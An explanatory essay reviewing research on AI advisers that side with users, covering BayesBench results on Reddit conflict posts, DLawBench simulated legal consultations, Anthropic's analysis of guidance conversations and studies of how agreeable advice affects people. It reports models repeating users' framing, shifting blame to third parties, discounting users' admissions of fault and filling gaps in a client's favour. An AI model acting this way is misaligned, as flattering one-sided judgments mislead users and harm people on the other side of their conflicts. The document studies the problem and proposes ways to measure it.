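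In most other cases, a chatbot can give some help and ask a question in the same reply. In the example of the cold supervisor, it could explain that two bad meetings have many possible causes, suggest asking for feedback, and then ask whether colleagues have noticed the same thing. The user can act on this advice without answering the question, and the advice doesn't depend on guessing the supervisor's motive.

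## Collecting the user's account without taking the user's side

A chatbot that asks about a cold supervisor will learn more, but only from the user. Yuan and colleagues found that chatbots often build on the user's theory in a single reply, and a longer conversation gives them more chances to do so. An adviser needs some sympathy to get the user to talk freely, but it also has to judge what it hears as an outsider would.

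### The same conflict, read or told in conversation

*BayesBench* tests whether talking to the user changes a model's judgment when the facts stay the same. It uses 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and treats the top-voted verdict as correct. By that standard, the poster was at fault in 14 posts and not at fault in 86. Claude Opus 4.6 split each post into short first-person pieces, usually about eight, and the tested model received them in story order.

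In the reading version, the pieces arrived as plain text, with only the word "Noted" between them. In the conversation version, the model acted as an adviser, with instructions to ask questions, reflect back what it heard and point out things the user might be missing, without simply agreeing or proposing solutions. After each piece, the researchers asked the model whether the poster was in the wrong and recorded the probability of each answer. They then deleted this question so it couldn't influence the rest of the conversation.

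A second copy of the same model played the poster. Before each message, it got a hidden note with the next piece of the story to reveal, which it rewrote as a casual text message while responding to the adviser. It could use only facts from the post. When the adviser asked questions, it often left out the assigned piece, so the researchers told it to answer first and then continue the story.

The questions therefore couldn't uncover anything new, because nearly every fact was disclosed on a fixed schedule whatever the adviser asked. This keeps the comparison fair, but it means the experiment tests the effect of talking to the user rather than the value of asking good questions.

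The simulated poster had one of three styles. The neutral poster told the story matter-of-factly and wanted an honest opinion. The conceding poster felt guilty and accepted criticism, while the defending poster blamed the other person and pushed back. The style should not change the verdict because the events are the same. In one post, for example, a brewery worker takes home damaged cans of beer after the boss has forbidden it, whether the worker feels remorseful or indignant afterwards.

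The researchers applied every style to every post, so a poster's expressions of guilt were unrelated to what they had done. A real user's guilt might reveal more, since someone who feels guilty may know something they haven't mentioned.

### How far conversation shifted the verdict

In conversation, the models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault than they did when reading the same facts. The gap was largest early on, when most of the facts given were background. It shrank for larger models as they received more facts, but smaller models tended to stay biased towards the user.

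*BayesBench* shows the size of this gap at each step only in graphs, but it gives numbers for the conversations. The table shows the average probability that the poster was at fault when the simulated poster was neutral.

| Model | Poster at fault: start | Poster at fault: end | Poster not at fault: end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 34% | 23% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 7% | 17% | 15% |
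| Llama 3, 8B | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 63% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 38% | 24% | 16% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 63% | 36% | 6% |

Only the largest model clearly separated the two kinds of post, and even that model ended at 36% when the poster was at fault. The smallest Qwen model gave posters who were at fault a lower probability than those who weren't.

A model should revise its first guess, so a change from start to end doesn't by itself show bias. But on posts where the poster was at fault, facts against them made up 26% of the pieces in the first third of the story and 54% in the last. A model that followed the evidence should have become more likely to blame the poster as the story went on, but Qwen 14B became less likely to, falling from 63% to 16%.

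By the end, conversation increased errors on posts where the poster was at fault and reduced them on the others. When the researchers gave both kinds of post equal weight, only Qwen 14B and 32B did considerably worse in conversation, by about two to three standard errors. The results for posters at fault are also uncertain because there were only 14 such posts.

The poster's style did not significantly affect the overall accuracy of the final verdicts. But the largest model responded to admissions of guilt, ending at 51% on average when a poster who was at fault conceded, compared with 36% when the poster was neutral.

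### What might cause the shift

The two versions also had different instructions. The instructions told the reading model that it was judging someone, and told the adviser to have a conversation with them. A model in the role of a listener may be more lenient even if it never asks a question. Giving both versions the same instructions would help separate the effect of the role from the effect of the conversation.

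Taking the user's side may also be only part of the explanation. In a parallel test, simulated patients accurately described their symptoms, and the models estimated how urgent each case was. Five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a lower probability after a conversation than after reading about the case, by 5 to 17 percentage points, while the two largest showed no clear difference. Nobody had accused the patients of anything, so conversation seems to make smaller models less accurate in general.

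The advisers' replies give more direct evidence of siding with the user. Claude Opus 4.7 coded the replies for the 14 posts in which the poster was at fault. The advisers repeated the poster's framing in 41–99% of replies, depending on the model and style. In 14–19%, they shifted responsibility from the poster to third parties. When the poster conceded fault, the advisers argued against the admission in 6–20% of replies. They were most likely to show more sympathy for the poster than for the other person when the poster was defensive.

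In the brewery case, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded to the conceding worker's admission with "I'm not judging you for this, by the way" and ended with a 6% probability that the worker was at fault. The 70-billion-parameter model pointed out that the boss had a valid reason for the ban and ended at 100%.

The coding scheme lists answering with a question as a way of avoiding a verdict, alongside hedging and switching to solutions. That is reasonable if the adviser already has the facts, but it puts a useful question about the boss's reasons in the same category as an evasive one. The published results don't show what the questions were about.

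The seven models are open-weight and have 3 to 70 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the chatbots most people now use. But newer models also take the user's side. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed about 38,000 such conversations. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. A common form was agreeing outright, based only on the user's account, that the other person was in the wrong.

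Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18%, compared with 9%), which they sometimes did by giving a lot of one-sided detail. An open question such as "What else happened?" could invite such detail. Anthropic used these patterns to create training scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6, though other changes between the two models may have contributed.

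### A full story with its claims untested

The "correct" verdicts in *BayesBench* also come from people who had read only the poster's account. Court cases provide a better standard because the judge has usually heard both sides. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) turned 461 Chinese and US court opinions into simulated legal consultations. For each fact, legal experts wrote down what the client believed and what the court record showed. In about two-thirds of the 5,532 pairs, the court record corrected, narrowed or rejected the client's version.

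The simulated client knew only their own version of events. A model acting as the lawyer could question the client for up to ten turns, then had to write a memo analyzing the case. Three other models scored the dialogue and memo. Legal experts checked 422 of the models' decisions about the lawyer's questions and legal analysis, and agreed with 95.5% of them.

The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for some of the 26 models tested. The first column measures how many of the facts the model collected, even if it misunderstood them. The second measures how many of the experts' recommended questions it asked, and the third measures how well its memo handled each fact in light of the court record.

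| Model | Facts collected | Recommended questions asked | Facts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

All five collected most of the client's story but were much worse at assessing it. Zhang and colleagues treat a large gap between the first and third columns as a sign of sycophancy, because the memo includes the client's story without correcting it. But a model that misunderstands the law would show the same gap, so we can't determine the cause from the scores alone.

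In one example, a client believed their employer had underpaid their year-end bonus by treating them as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about the contract, the job change and the salary records. It scored 0.95 for collecting facts and 1.0 for keeping its claims to what the consultation supported, but only 0.10 for handling the facts correctly.

The model based its memo on the client's theory that the money was owed. The memo focused on the unapproved job change and the deadline for making a claim, but the client's main problem was proving that anyone had promised the bonus and that its size depended on the job title. A memo can therefore be wrong even when it accurately reflects everything the client said.

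The researchers call one of the underlying errors "misfocused follow-up", which means asking questions that complete the client's theory instead of testing it. For example, a lawyer model asks for documents proving that the client's job didn't change without first checking whether it did.

The model can also fill gaps in the client's favor. In another case, a client complained about an online post that reported suspected abuse of a child. The client gave short, evasive answers, and Kimi K2.6 wrote a memo that treated the report as fabricated and the child's photo as identifiable, though it had established neither. Across the benchmark, models did worse with clients who were reluctant to talk or deferred to the lawyer than with clients who challenged the lawyer. This matters for moral advice because users may be vague about what they did.

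### Whether agreeable advice changes what people do

An adviser's bias matters more if people act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided without advice.

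| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Conversations in which the adviser affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% | – |
| Conversations in which the adviser challenged it | 0% | 3% | – |

Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in donations were not significant. This is weak evidence that AI advice had no effect, because the margins of error are compatible with an AI adviser reducing the average donation by about £10 or increasing it by about £1, compared with no advice.

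The AI also seems to have adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. A model's verdict in isolation may therefore be a poor predictor of the advice it gives in conversation, as Maier and colleagues also conclude.

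A donation to charity also differs from a quarrel because no second person disputes the user's story. There is some evidence that agreement does more harm in conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic advice were less willing to repair a conflict than people who received non-sycophantic advice, by 28% in a study using hypothetical chats and 10% in one using live chats. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may be part of the reason. These figures measure what people said they were willing to do, whereas the donation study measured real choices about money.

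### Asking for the other side

An adviser should therefore also ask for the other person's account, or for facts that could count against the user. The table contrasts such questions with ones that only add detail to the user's version. The last question is adapted from the experts' list for an inheritance case in *DLawBench*, and the others are illustrative.

| What the user says | Adds to the user's version | Could count against it |
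|---|---|---|
| My employer underpaid my bonus | How much less did you get than you expected? | What do your contract and the bonus policy say? |
| I took home damaged beer that would have gone to waste | How much would they have thrown away? | What reason did your boss give for the ban? |
| My friend won't repay me | How long have you been waiting? | What did they say when you last asked? |
| My father left me everything in his will | When did he write it? | Which parts of the will do your relatives dispute? |

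The questions in the last column are about words, documents and events, because the user could only guess at what the friend is thinking. The recommended δ-Clarify question "What does your sister think about this?" also calls for a guess unless the sister has given her opinion. "What did your sister say when you told her?" would be better.

ClarifyDelphi's raters asked whether any answer to a question could reverse the default judgment. If the user is already inclined to blame themselves, an answer that reverses that judgment might be an excuse. To avoid taking the user's side, the adviser should also check whether any plausible answer to its questions would make the user look worse. If none would, it is only gathering support for the user's side.

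An AI system may also need to ask early about the user's own actions, with a question such as "What did you do when she said no?" People often begin with background, and a system that stops after two or three questions may never reach the part of the story that counts against them.

The user may still misquote the other person or leave out their best argument. The adviser can keep the two accounts separate, as the legal experts did, and make its advice depend on the disputed point. For example, it could say that the friend is behaving badly if they have ignored two reminders, but not if they asked for more time and the user agreed.

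Asking about the other person's side or the user's own faults can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues note that real clients may hold back out of shame or fear, especially in cases of abuse. If a user describes a violent partner, asking for the partner's version could sound like disbelief, so the adviser should first ask whether the user is safe. Searching for faults can also bias the verdict against the user. Most of the posters in *BayesBench* were not at fault, and an adviser that suspected every user would misjudge many of them.

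No published study appears to have tested whether asking for the other party's account leads to better judgments. *DLawBench* comes closest by measuring the share of recommended questions asked, but it counts questions that test the client's story together with routine requests for dates and documents. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that agrees with users, one that presents several perspectives and one that questions their views. The three differ in their whole manner, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a particular question.

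Researchers could adapt *BayesBench* to test this. The simulated poster would reveal unfavorable facts about themselves only when a question called for them, as a real user might. One adviser would ask ordinary follow-up questions, and another would replace one of these with a question about the other person's account. The researchers would then compare each adviser's verdict with the verdict on the full post. About half the posters would need to be at fault, so that the researchers could check whether the question about the other person just made the adviser harsher. Conflicts that both people had described separately would be even better, because the researchers could compare the poster's report of the other side with what that person said.
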